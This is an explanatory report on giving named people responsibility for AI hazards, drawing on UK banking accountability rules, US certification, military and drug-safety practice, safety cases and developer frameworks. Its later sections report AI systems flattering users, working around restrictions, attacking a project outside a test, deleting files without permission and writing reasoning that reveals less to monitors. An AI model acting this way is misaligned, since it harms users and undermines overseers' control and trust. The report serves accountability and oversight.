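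The company would need about 300 hazards in all if each one were independent. But hazards handled by the same team tend to have similar outcomes, because well-run teams close more of them. The company therefore has to multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of hazards per team and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a team are, from 0 to 1. With ten hazards per team and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, which raises the total to 570, or 285 hazards from about 29 teams in each group. A developer that logs 200 suitable hazards a year would take nearly three years to collect that many, so several developers would do better to pool theirs.

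A smaller effect would be much harder to find. Detecting a rise from 60 to 65 per cent takes nearly 1,500 hazards in each group, even before adjusting for teams. Meta could measure an 11.6 per cent time saving because its engineers make a very large number of code changes.

Managers could also weaken the comparison by informally putting someone in charge of hazards assigned to a team. If they did this for 30 per cent of those hazards, and the informal owners were just as effective as the named ones, the expected difference would shrink from 15 points to 10.5, and the trial would need about twice as many hazards. The researchers should record how often this happens but still compare the groups as randomly assigned, because the managers who step in are probably the better ones.

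A third group would make the trial more useful. Its owners would be named in the log, and they would have a fixed sum to spend without asking anyone and the right to delay a release by a week. If owners who were only named did no better than teams, but owners with money and the power to delay did better, that would support the obvious reading of the English GP scheme. Lawmakers would also learn that a list of job titles isn't enough.

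The company shouldn't leave a potentially lethal hazard without an owner for the sake of an experiment. It could limit the trial to ordinary hazards, such as the wrongful deletion of recoverable files, though the results might not apply to biological or cyber risks. It could also give every team named owners eventually, choose at random which teams get them first, and use the teams still waiting as the comparison.

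A named person has more reason than a team to declare a hazard closed, so on-time closure shouldn't be the only measure. Reviewers who don't know which group a hazard came from should also grade each fix, and someone should check six months later whether the problem has returned.

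## What changed when executives in finance became personally answerable?

Since 2016, Britain's financial regulators have made the executives who run banks personally answerable for particular parts of the business, and can fine those who neglect their responsibilities. These executives already had the means to carry out their duties, whereas doctors in the English GP scheme had few. Most of the executives think the regime has improved behaviour, but there is much less evidence that it has prevented failures.

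### How the UK regime works

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, and wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets.

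The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the regime's main parts. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. Some duties come with the post, so the head of operations answers for technology. The firm must assign others, such as outsourcing, but can give them to any suitable senior manager. The firm also keeps a responsibilities map, a single document that lists everyone's duties. A supervisor could see from the map that nobody was responsible for outsourcing, which would be easy to miss in the individual statements.

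The regulators approve senior managers before they take up their posts. Firms must certify each year that more junior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs.

Senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control and within the rules. They may delegate work, but they have to choose the delegate sensibly and keep checking their work. To fine a manager under the statutory duty of responsibility, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager failed to do what someone in that position could reasonably be expected to do. The government first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began. Regulators can also use separate conduct rules for individuals, which apply a similar test.

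### A technology launch with a named owner

TSB, a bank with 5.2 million customers, split from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell, which bid for TSB in 2015, wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new system.

Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, managed the project and the relationship with SABIS. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause "operational instability" and "poor customer outcomes". He had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company until he joined TSB in October 2015, so he knew the supplier well and had reason to trust it.

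TSB oversaw the project through the "three lines" model, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports on it. As the owner, Abarca could delay the migration, and he was instrumental in postponing it from 5 November 2017. But almost a month before TSB had finished the new plan, it told the public that it would migrate in early 2018. By January, the bank's risk specialists were warning that an April migration would depart from three of the plan's 15 principles for limiting operational risk.

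There were other warnings. TSB had moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and each had run into problems. Some came from faults that testing had missed. SABIS also relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no contracts of its own. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS was up to the job. The decision then came down to two weeks in April 2018:

| Date | Event |
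|---|---|
| 4 April | SABIS asks its four critical suppliers to confirm that they are ready |
| 5 April | SABIS writes to Abarca that three have confirmed, and that it feels "comfortable" about the tests still to come |
| 10 April | The fourth supplier confirms; TSB's board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system |
| 17 April | Abarca attests that SABIS "is prepared" and that its confirmation "can be relied upon" |
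| 18 April | The board considers a 972-page memo that recommends going ahead; SABIS's letter is not in the board's papers |
| 20–22 April | TSB moves to the new platform |

SABIS's letter was partly a forecast. All but one of its suppliers' confirmations came with unfinished tasks or tests. Abarca knew that work was outstanding, but he didn't ask for an updated letter or check whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it. The board relied on a single paragraph in his attestation. The other executives had each attested, in identical words, that their own departments were ready.

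The customers' data arrived safely, but many customers could not access their money online, by phone or in a branch. The failure affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers. TSB could not return to the Lloyds system and took until December to resolve everything. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress and a fine of £48.65 million, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

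In April 2023, five years after the migration, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620. It started from 15 per cent of his annual income of about £777,000 and took off 30 per cent because he settled. It found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly and had relied too much on the letter, but not that he had been dishonest or reckless.

### Did ownership prevent anything?

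The UK's Senior Managers Regime didn't prevent the failure of TSB's IT migration in April 2018. The regime had been in force for two years, and the responsibility of Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, for the migration was in writing. Those documents were most useful afterwards, when they showed who should have questioned the letter from the supplier, Sabis, about its readiness.

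However, one failure can't show how often owners prevent others. Regulators publish notices about launches that go wrong, not about launches that an owner stopped in time. The 2017 postponement may have prevented something worse, and few people would remember it if the April migration had gone well.

TSB had separated the risk owner from the people who accepted the risk, but those people saw the owner's summary instead of the evidence. Attaching SABIS's letter would have been easy, and a director who read that tests were still to come might have asked for the results.

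For its 2020 evaluation of the whole regime, the PRA interviewed practitioners, surveyed its own supervisors, and sent a voluntary survey to 140 firms, 120 of which replied. Among the senior managers who answered, 94 per cent said the regime had brought meaningful change for the better in the industry, and 83 per cent had seen it in their own working practices or those of close colleagues. About 70 per cent of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Firms also reported better handovers between senior staff, which matter when a risk lasts longer than its owner's time in the role.

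Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10 per cent of the firms the PRA regulates. The sample size is a minor weakness, since 120 replies from a fair sample would put the 94 per cent within about four points of the true figure. A bigger weakness, as the PRA acknowledges, is that it was asking firms about its own rules. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank staff instead. In 2016, 58 per cent agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and by 2019, 66 per cent did. Staff have less reason to flatter their bosses, but the mix of employees surveyed changed over those years, and there was no comparison group.

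The PRA's records of what firms and regulators did are less impressive:

- Between 2014 and 2018, firms cut someone's bonus after nearly 400 serious risk events, but the PRA couldn't confirm that the regime had added to this.
- In about four and a half years, firms notified the PRA of 16 breaches of the conduct rules by senior managers, who held about 7,850 posts between them.
- From January 2016 to late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals. The cases it had completed mostly concerned older rules.

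The evaluation doesn't compare the number of outages, scandals or losses before and after 2016, so it can't show whether the regime made banks safer.

Executives probably worry more about a long investigation and a damaged career than about a fine. There were 26 investigations in five years, or about one a year for every 1,500 posts. Even if each had ended in a fine as large as Abarca's, the average cost would have been about £54 per post per year. The regime's first fine on a senior manager came in 2018 and was for something other than neglecting a risk. The regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

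The PRA regards the regime mainly as a tool for supervisors. After meeting a bank, supervisors increasingly write to ask which senior manager will deal with each key risk, or, in the words of Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, "which senior manager is on the hook". Because they ask before a failure, the question has a better chance of preventing one than a fine does.

### What American executives sign

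Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have read the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or omission and its accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, say that they have recently evaluated them, and confirm that they have told the auditors about any significant weakness and any fraud by managers. The part about controls is important because an officer who knew very little could honestly sign the rest.

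The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, imposed a similar requirement on 27 June 2002, when it ordered the top officers of 688 large firms to certify their accounts by 14 August. If investors thought a personal signature made accounts more reliable, the shares of firms that certified should have risen. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant reaction, either for firms that certified or for those that missed the deadline. Haslem's explanation, in a Florida State University news release (2007), was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

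Other studies of the same order found an effect. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports that the shares of certifying firms did better than expected on average. Hirtle, in *Stock market reaction to financial statement certification by bank holding company CEOs*, found a gain of 0.3 to 0.6 per cent on the day of certification among 42 banking groups, mostly at those that signed early. For a bank worth $10 billion, that would be $30 million to $60 million. Investors find it hard to judge a bank's assets from outside, so they may learn more from a signature at a bank than from one at another kind of firm.

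These results don't settle whether signing makes executives more careful, because they measure investors' opinions. A share price could stay flat even if every officer had checked the accounts more thoroughly. The president also signed Sarbanes-Oxley on 30 July, between the order and the deadline, so investors already knew that all listed companies would soon have to certify.

*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) examined company accounts and found that firms whose officers certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their earnings. But honest managers are probably the most likely to volunteer, and a compulsory signature can't distinguish them in the same way.

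### Side effects, and some replies

Personal liability can put the blame on the wrong person, as in the "moral crumple zone" described earlier. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame went to the pilots, who had suddenly had to take over from the automation.

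Abarca doesn't fit the term well, because he ran the project and had already helped to delay it once. Still, the board's own chief risk officer had given it the same warnings about SABIS in October 2017. The reasonable steps test offers some protection from scapegoating, since the regulator has to show what the manager could have done differently, but it protects only managers with real authority.

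The most common complaint is about defensive paperwork. UK Finance's *SMCR*, which reports on a survey of the trade body's members, describes a focus on recording decisions instead of looking at a firm's culture as a whole. Half the firms in the PRA's survey said the industry had become more averse to risk, and some partly blamed uncertainty about what they had to document. The regime was meant to encourage some caution, but a 972-page memo is more useful for protecting the people who wrote it than for informing a board.

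Liability could also encourage people to hide problems, because executives who may be punished over risks they know about have a reason not to look for them. The regime counters this well for senior managers. The PRA faulted Abarca for what he failed to find out, and senior managers must tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. Employers have more reason to hide problems. They must report past misconduct when a banker changes jobs, but a bad reference can end a career because some firms are nervous about hiring anyone who has one. The 16 notifications may mean that senior managers behaved well or that firms did not report misconduct.

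There is some evidence that the regime deters good candidates. In the PRA's survey, 83 per cent of firms said the regime had not made senior posts harder to fill, though a few found it hard to recruit heads of operations. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), several firms said that personal accountability put off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. But these firms also wanted lighter rules, and nobody has counted the people who turned down a job.

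### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government consulted on changes in July 2025 and now wants to halve the regime's burden on firms. It plans to move the annual certification of less senior staff and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the law to the regulators' rulebooks. Firms could also appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. The duty to take reasonable steps would remain. The changes need a new law, and the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) page listed the bill as in the House of Commons on 27 November.

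In October 2026 the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA estimates that the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). Ending certification seems reasonable, since several firms told the Treasury that the certificates had become a formality.

Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that weaker checks on senior appointments could let unsuitable people through. By 2020 the PRA had never formally rejected a candidate, but firms withdrew 98 applications in a single year, some perhaps because they expected a refusal.

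A smaller reform, in effect since April 2026, gives firms up to six months to tell the regulators about changes to the map, according to the law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*. A supervisor who uses the map to find out who owns a risk may therefore get an outdated answer.

### Banks that use AI, and companies that build it

The regime already covers a bank's use of AI, because the executive who runs lending remains responsible if a model makes the lending decisions. The debate in 2026 was about what reasonable steps that executive would have to take in such a case. The FCA published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance in July, after MPs had criticised regulators (Computer Weekly, *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review*, 2026). In *What the FCA's Mills review means for financial services* (2026), the lawyers Caws and Tham argued that regulators' expectations will have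 to change as AI becomes more autonomous.

In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects. An executive who doesn't know what counts as reasonable will be tempted to document everything.

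Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human check an AI system's decisions (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Their view is reasonable, because an employee who approves 600 decisions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each and could easily be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The executive who chose the system and set the workload can change both.

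AI developers could adopt the responsibilities map almost unchanged. If each of six frontier developers listed ten executives, a regulator would have 60 statements to read, whereas the PRA covers thousands of posts. Based on the lesson from TSB, a research leader who tells the board that an outside laboratory found a model safe should also attach the laboratory's report and state which tests are finished and on which model version.

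Penalties would be harder to copy in AI. The PRA could fine Abarca because TSB had broken detailed rules on outsourcing. Most frontier AI laws instead hold a company to its own framework, which may be too vague to break. The PRA could also ask what a competent chief information officer would have done, since banks had moved computer systems many times before. Nobody has comparable experience of keeping a highly capable model under control, so a regulator might be unable to prove that a leader acted unreasonably, or might judge the leader with hindsight.

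The delay would also matter more with AI. Abarca was fined five years after the migration, and in that time an AI developer could have replaced its models several times. TSB could compensate its customers, but no company could compensate for a catastrophe. An AI regulator would get more from the PRA's habit of asking who is accountable, provided it asked before the release and read the evidence the executive was relying on.

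## Who takes on a hazard discovered after release?

Developers can name owners before release only for risks that somebody has already identified. Other hazards appear once customers start using the model, when the people who built it may have moved to another project. Somebody then has to work out whether a complaint describes a real hazard, limit the harm, and check whether the argument for releasing the model still holds. AI laws and safety frameworks cover parts of this work, especially reporting, but they rarely make one person responsible for a new hazard from the first report until the case is closed.

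### From the first report to closure

Trials miss rare hazards that ordinary use reveals. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks. A developer that runs 6,000 trials has about a 6 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99999⁶⁰⁰⁰). After release, at 100,000 tasks a day, the harm will occur about once a day. But if customers notice one case in ten and report one in five of those, the developer will hear about it only about once every 50 days.

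Developers can shorten that wait by looking for problems themselves. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using a reasoning model to search real conversations for subtle signs that the AI failed the user, including failures the user hasn't noticed. This can reveal hazards nobody thought to test for. It probably works less well for an agent that tidies folders overnight, because no user is there to react.

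Whoever receives a report has to decide whether it describes a new hazard or a known one that is worse than recorded in the log. A known hazard goes to its existing owner, and a new one goes first to whoever owns the search for unlisted hazards.

Deciding who takes on a hazard discovered after release depends on what evidence survives. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what developers and deployers should keep for investigators. In one example, an agent changed the settings on a user's computer until it stopped working. To tell whether the agent misread an instruction or a tool was faulty, an investigator would want the commands the agent ran and the reasoning it wrote beforehand. When one company builds the model and another runs the product, each may hold only part of that record.

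The owner usually has to limit the harm before anyone understands the cause. They might restore the previous model, remove one permission, or stop the agent. OpenAI paused staff use of a long-running model after it worked around the company's restrictions, then rebuilt the safeguards, partly with tests based on those incidents. Such tests are worth keeping because the same behaviour can return in the next model.

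An interim measure needs an expiry date, or it will become permanent by default. Before that date, the owner reopens the safety case and identifies the claims that the new hazard contradicts. The independent reviewer checks the revised argument, and the risk acceptor either signs to accept the new level of risk or withdraws the product. The earlier signature doesn't cover this hazard, because the acceptor didn't know about it when signing. The owner can close the hazard only with evidence that the fix works.

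### Aircraft and medicines already in use

Under MIL-STD-882E, the American military's system safety standard, the programme office keeps looking for hazards after a system enters service, taking account of new users, software, missions and accident data, according to AcqNotes' *Element 8 “Manage Life-Cycle Risk”*. The usual rules on who accepts a risk apply to any new hazard, and apply again if a known hazard proves more dangerous than engineers thought, as AcqNotes' guide to the preceding step explains.

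This caused trouble for aircraft that were already flying. Nobody may expose people to a known hazard before an official accepts the risk, so the discovery of a High risk meant getting a signature instantly or grounding the fleet. Forbes (2015), in *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems*, a briefing from US Air Force headquarters, called this an "impossible situation" and described the policy that the Air Force published that September to deal with it:

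- Within 24 hours of identifying the risk, the programme manager notifies the acquisition executive and the commander who represents the users.
- The notice automatically accepts the risk for a period that the manager chooses, typically several days, unless either of them objects.
- During those days the manager warns the units that fly the aircraft, looks for quick changes in procedure, and submits a fuller assessment.
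- The manager then requests a longer acceptance, to give engineers time to work out whether they can modify the aircraft, at what cost and by when.
- If nothing more can reduce the risk, the acceptance can run for the rest of the aircraft's life.

The manager can also recommend grounding the fleet, but only the commanders who operate the aircraft can order it, each for their own part of the fleet. If the acquisition executive or the users' representative won't accept the risk, each commander must either ground their aircraft or accept the risk personally.

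The weakness is that for those first few days, the risk counts as accepted even if nobody has signed. An AI developer could copy the deadlines but keep the risky feature off unless somebody signs. Grounding a fleet may leave soldiers without support, whereas a developer can often return customers to last month's model within a day.

European drug law assigns responsibility to a person rather than hazard by hazard. A company licensed to sell a medicine must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, which means monitoring the safety of medicines in use. The company must have this person "permanently and continuously", and they must live in the European Economic Area, according to *Role and responsibilities of the person responsible for pharmacovigilance* from the Belgian regulator AFMPS. ProPharma's *The QPPV* explains that the role covers every aspect of safety monitoring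 for the company's authorised products.

A company can't leave the post of qualified person empty while it looks for a successor. The British regulator, the MHRA, grants no temporary exemption, and the EU also expects a back-up for absences. Changes of person are also recorded. The European Medicines Agency's *New Organisation First User EU QPPV/RP or Change of EU QPPV/RP* gives one procedure for organisations that already have a qualified person and another for those that have none.

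The qualified person makes sure that somebody is always watching for hazards, but doesn't decide alone whether a medicine stays on sale. The Air Force rule sets out who must decide and how quickly, but it depends on a programme manager noticing the hazard. AI developers need both constant monitoring and a rule on who decides and by when. A frontier developer could appoint one permanent head of post-release monitoring, with a deputy, and a regulator could telephone to check that the role is covered. The developer could give the head 24 hours to report each serious new hazard to a risk owner and an acceptor.

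### Safety cases that update themselves

A safety case written for a release goes out of date as the model and its users change. Feakins and colleagues note that the safety cases proposed for frontier AI mostly justify a finished system at deployment, sometimes with monitoring afterwards. In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic" safety cases for frontier AI that connect each claim to live measurements.

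*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main parts of that proposal. A safety performance indicator is a measurement that bears on a claim, and a checkable safety argument links the claim to the current state of the system. When a measurement changes, software can flag the affected claims, and people revise the case with some automated help. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated this on a template for cyber risks, which shows that the method can be set up but not that it catches hazards sooner in a working product.

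For the fictional office agent, one claim might be that customers can restore any file the agent deletes. The indicator could be the share of weekly test restores that succeed, with an alert below 99 per cent. If the figure fell to 96 per cent after a software update, the claim would lose its support that week instead of at the next annual review.

The idea of updating a safety argument while a system is in use is older than frontier AI. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits it to Denney and colleagues, and describes several ways to treat evidence of problems. Under the strictest approach, a single breach of an indicator refutes the safety claim. The paper's own method raises or lowers confidence in the claim as evidence arrives.

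Subjective logic splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against, the usual formulas are:

belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

Suppose the office agent stays within its daily limit for 30 days. Belief in the claim that it is under control rises to 30/32, or 0.94. If it then breaks the limit three days in a row, belief falls only to 30/35, or 0.86, because the formula gives an old good day as much weight as a recent bad one. If another team had upgraded the model just before those three days, the 30 good days would be almost no evidence about the agent customers now have. A developer that uses this method should discard or discount old observations after every upgrade, and should let some breaches refute a claim outright.

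Upgrades are another problem for downstream deployers. Lee and colleagues point out that the company that maintains a model may change it without notice, so the deployer, unlike an airline using certified software, can't freeze the version it assessed. They propose a shared registry of validated safety cases that oversight bodies could use to trace changes between versions.

Indicators can also become less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour, according to Fortune (2026). A monitor that reads this reasoning might then raise fewer alerts because the reasoning contains less evidence, and the safety case would appear to improve. Each indicator therefore needs an action owner who checks, for each new model, that the indicator still detects known bad behaviour. Indicators also cannot track a hazard that nobody has imagined.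 For example, the restore tests would not detect damage to files that the agent left in place.

### What developers promise to do

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then follow set procedures to decide whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Investigators establish the root cause, scope and impact, and the company takes longer-term steps to address the cause.

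Under the framework, OpenAI will also reassess the risks of a model covered by the EU's AI Act and update the model report "as appropriate" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting those risks. Its examples are a change in capabilities after further training, a new use or integration that adds risk, and a serious incident. This is close to the American rule on raised risks, but OpenAI doesn't say which member of staff has to form that belief, or how soon.

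xAI does give the watching to its risk owners, as described earlier. Their findings lead to fewer firm duties. xAI will investigate a critical incident, but it "may" cut off the accounts involved, "may" carry out a post-mortem and "may" use the lessons to change its practices. A serious incident is one of the points at which it may run a smaller evaluation, and a full assessment takes place at least once a year. An xAI risk owner could therefore spot a hazard in February and have no guarantee that the company would reassess the model before winter.

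Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks for SaferAI, and nine got 10 per cent or less for having a process to find new areas of risk after release. Meta and Cohere scored highest, with 50 per cent each. Meta describes periodic exercises and workshops to look for new threats, but not how often it holds them. Ten of the twelve scored between 0 and 10 per cent on adding new risks to their risk models, which describe how a harm could come about.

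Meta scored 75 per cent on that second measure because it allows for "entirely new risk domains" and commits to designing new tests for them. But its process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from end to end, so a model that helped a criminal with nine steps out of ten would not trigger it. Developers would do better to log a hazard on the first credible report, when investigating it still takes little work, and keep the high threshold for drastic action.

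Companies scored somewhat better on checking whether existing safeguards still work. Anthropic and OpenAI led with 43 per cent, though six companies scored 10 per cent or less. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to specify in advance what evidence would show that a model with stronger safeguards was operating within the accepted range of risk. This requirement is a simple version of a dynamic safety case, and it makes bad results harder for a risk owner to explain away later.

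### Deadlines for reporting

The law is more exact about when a company must tell the authorities. The EU deadlines below are for the first report and run from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California, SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
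| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

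The EU code also calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. These updates give the AI Office a reason to ask about progress on a fix, whereas a single early report could leave it with only a description of the problem.

Short reporting deadlines leave little time for triage. If an engineer recognises a critical incident at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the lawyers see the message at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 of the 72 hours New York allows for reporting may have gone. To meet the deadline reliably, a company needs somebody with the authority to report on call at weekends. That person isn't necessarily the risk owner, and filing the report doesn't mean anybody has started work on the hazard.

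The definitions also leave gaps. California's definitions mostly concern death, injury and catastrophic risk, so they may not cover a strange but harmless episode, even if it is the best available warning of something worse.

### Three incidents and their owners

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and made it excessively flattering. The company later said some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its other tests and a trial with users had looked good, though it had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update. The update had reached users by 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on 27 April as a stopgap, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

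OpenAI responded quickly, partly because it could return to an older version. It accepted as a company that it had made the wrong call. It is not publicly known whether one person owned the risk of sycophancy, or who weighed the testers' unease against the good results. An owner might have made the same choice, but would have had to respond to the testers' concerns first.

The second case began with a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had filled with their own messages. OpenAI confirmed its role in September 2026 and said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such behaviour, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The article, citing Reuters, said OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks. It also said the incident didn't clearly fit the EU code's categories of security breach or serious harm.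 Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover it.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company also introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally. The framework covers how OpenAI will track, investigate and disclose model misalignment, and what each report will include. It is voluntary, so OpenAI can change the timetable it has set itself.

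The six reports disclosed hazards that OpenAI may not have been legally required to make public, and other developers can now test for them. But the oldest hazard could have been about 180 days old when the reports came out, twelve times California's limit for reporting critical incidents. If Reuters was right about the wiki, people with the power to act knew of the hazard well before the public did, but that doesn't establish that any of them owned it. None of the six hazards has a publicly known individual owner.

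The third case involved two organisations. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by AISI, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project outside the test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that no harm resulted. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. AISI controlled the environment and Anthropic had trained the model. The incident would not have happened if the environment had been sealed or the model had been better behaved.

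OpenAI had similar trouble that summer, when two outside testing partners identified incidents in which a model went beyond the limits of a cyber evaluation. OpenAI (2026) blamed the combination of the test set-up and the models' growing abilities. Testing with lowered safeguards will continue because testers sometimes need it to measure the worst a model can do.

For the AISI test, it is clear what each organisation controlled, but not who at either one owned the risk that the model would reach outsiders. Before such a test, each side should name an owner in writing. The tester's owner would be responsible for containment, and the developer's for disclosing any known tendency of the model to ignore limits. Both owners need the power to stop the test. They should also agree who will warn an outsider such as the software project's maintainer, who has no contract with either organisation.

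### How hazards lose their owners

A reorganisation can remove many hazard owners at once, whereas a resignation removes only one. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. Goryachev (2026) adds in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* that OpenAI had recruited the team's leader from Anthropic five months earlier. The head of preparedness was one of the few officers listed in OpenAI's May framework.

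Moving these duties could help if it puts biological experts closer to the engineers who build the safeguards. It could also leave some hazards without an owner, especially those that took someone an hour a week and were never in a job description. A company can find these by going through the hazard log line by line before it dissolves a team and asking someone in the new group to sign for each entry. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did this.

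A hazard can also remain after the model in which it first appeared is retired. The person responsible for that model moves on, but the replacement model may have learned the same behaviour from the same training data. Retiring a model can create new hazards too, for instance if a hospital's software switches automatically to a model that nobody at the hospital has tested. The old model's owner should remain responsible for each open hazard until the new model's owner has accepted it or shown that it no longer applies.

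When one company builds a product on another's model, the two split the work of handling hazards found after release. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when the agent makes destructive changes or handles sensitive data. The service can stop a conversation, but it runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step in advance. OpenAI also warns that it can miss problems, so deployers should still require human approval for consequential actions.

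That division is sensible, provided someone at the deployer knows about it. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), another AI-generated summary, says several developers reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had deleted files and entire databases without permission, despite earlier warnings from OpenAI about such risks. A warning in a model's documentation doesn't make any customer the owner of the hazard. The model's developer could ask each large customer to name someone to receive such warnings and confirm that the product's permissions reflect them.

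Open weights are the hardest case because anybody can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The developer can withdraw its own copy and publish a safer version, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. If people download a model 50,000 times and replace 95 per cent of those copies within a month of a warning, 2,500 remain, including those of anyone who wanted the dangerous behaviour.

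The owner of an open model cannot switch it off after release, but can still warn the websites that host it and help other companies detect its misuse. Before publication, the risk acceptor should therefore assume that every hazard found later will be permanent and that some users will remove every removable safeguard.

### The office agent after Helen Marsh leaves

The fictional office agent went to selected customers on 3 March, with Helen Marsh as risk owner and a limit of 5,000 tasks a day. By summer it was handling 100,000 tasks a day, and Marsh had left.

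| Date | Event | Who has the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Piotr Wolski completes 6,000 trials in old folders without a wrongful deletion | Marsh |
| 29 May | Ingrid Falk accepts the risk of full release from 1 June, until 30 November or the next model change | Marsh |
| 31 July | Marsh leaves; the log still lists her, and her post is vacant | Nobody |
| 18 August, 9.10 a.m. | A customer finds its recovery folder empty, and support staff forward the report to Marsh's address | Nobody |
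| 18 August, 10.10 a.m. | Nobody has acknowledged the report within an hour, so the agent loses permission to delete | Nobody |
| 18 August, 2 p.m. | Falk appoints Nadia Rahman, who runs document tools, as interim owner | Rahman |
| 19 August | Wolski finds that the agent has emptied 79 recovery folders, and support staff contact every customer affected | Rahman |
| 20 August | Falk finds 11 other hazards under Marsh's name and gives each a new owner | Rahman |
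| 25 August | Engineers block the agent from changing the recovery folder | Rahman |
| 1 September | Ruth Tanner approves the revised safety case; Falk accepts a release limited to 5,000 tasks a day; Rahman takes over Marsh's post | Rahman |
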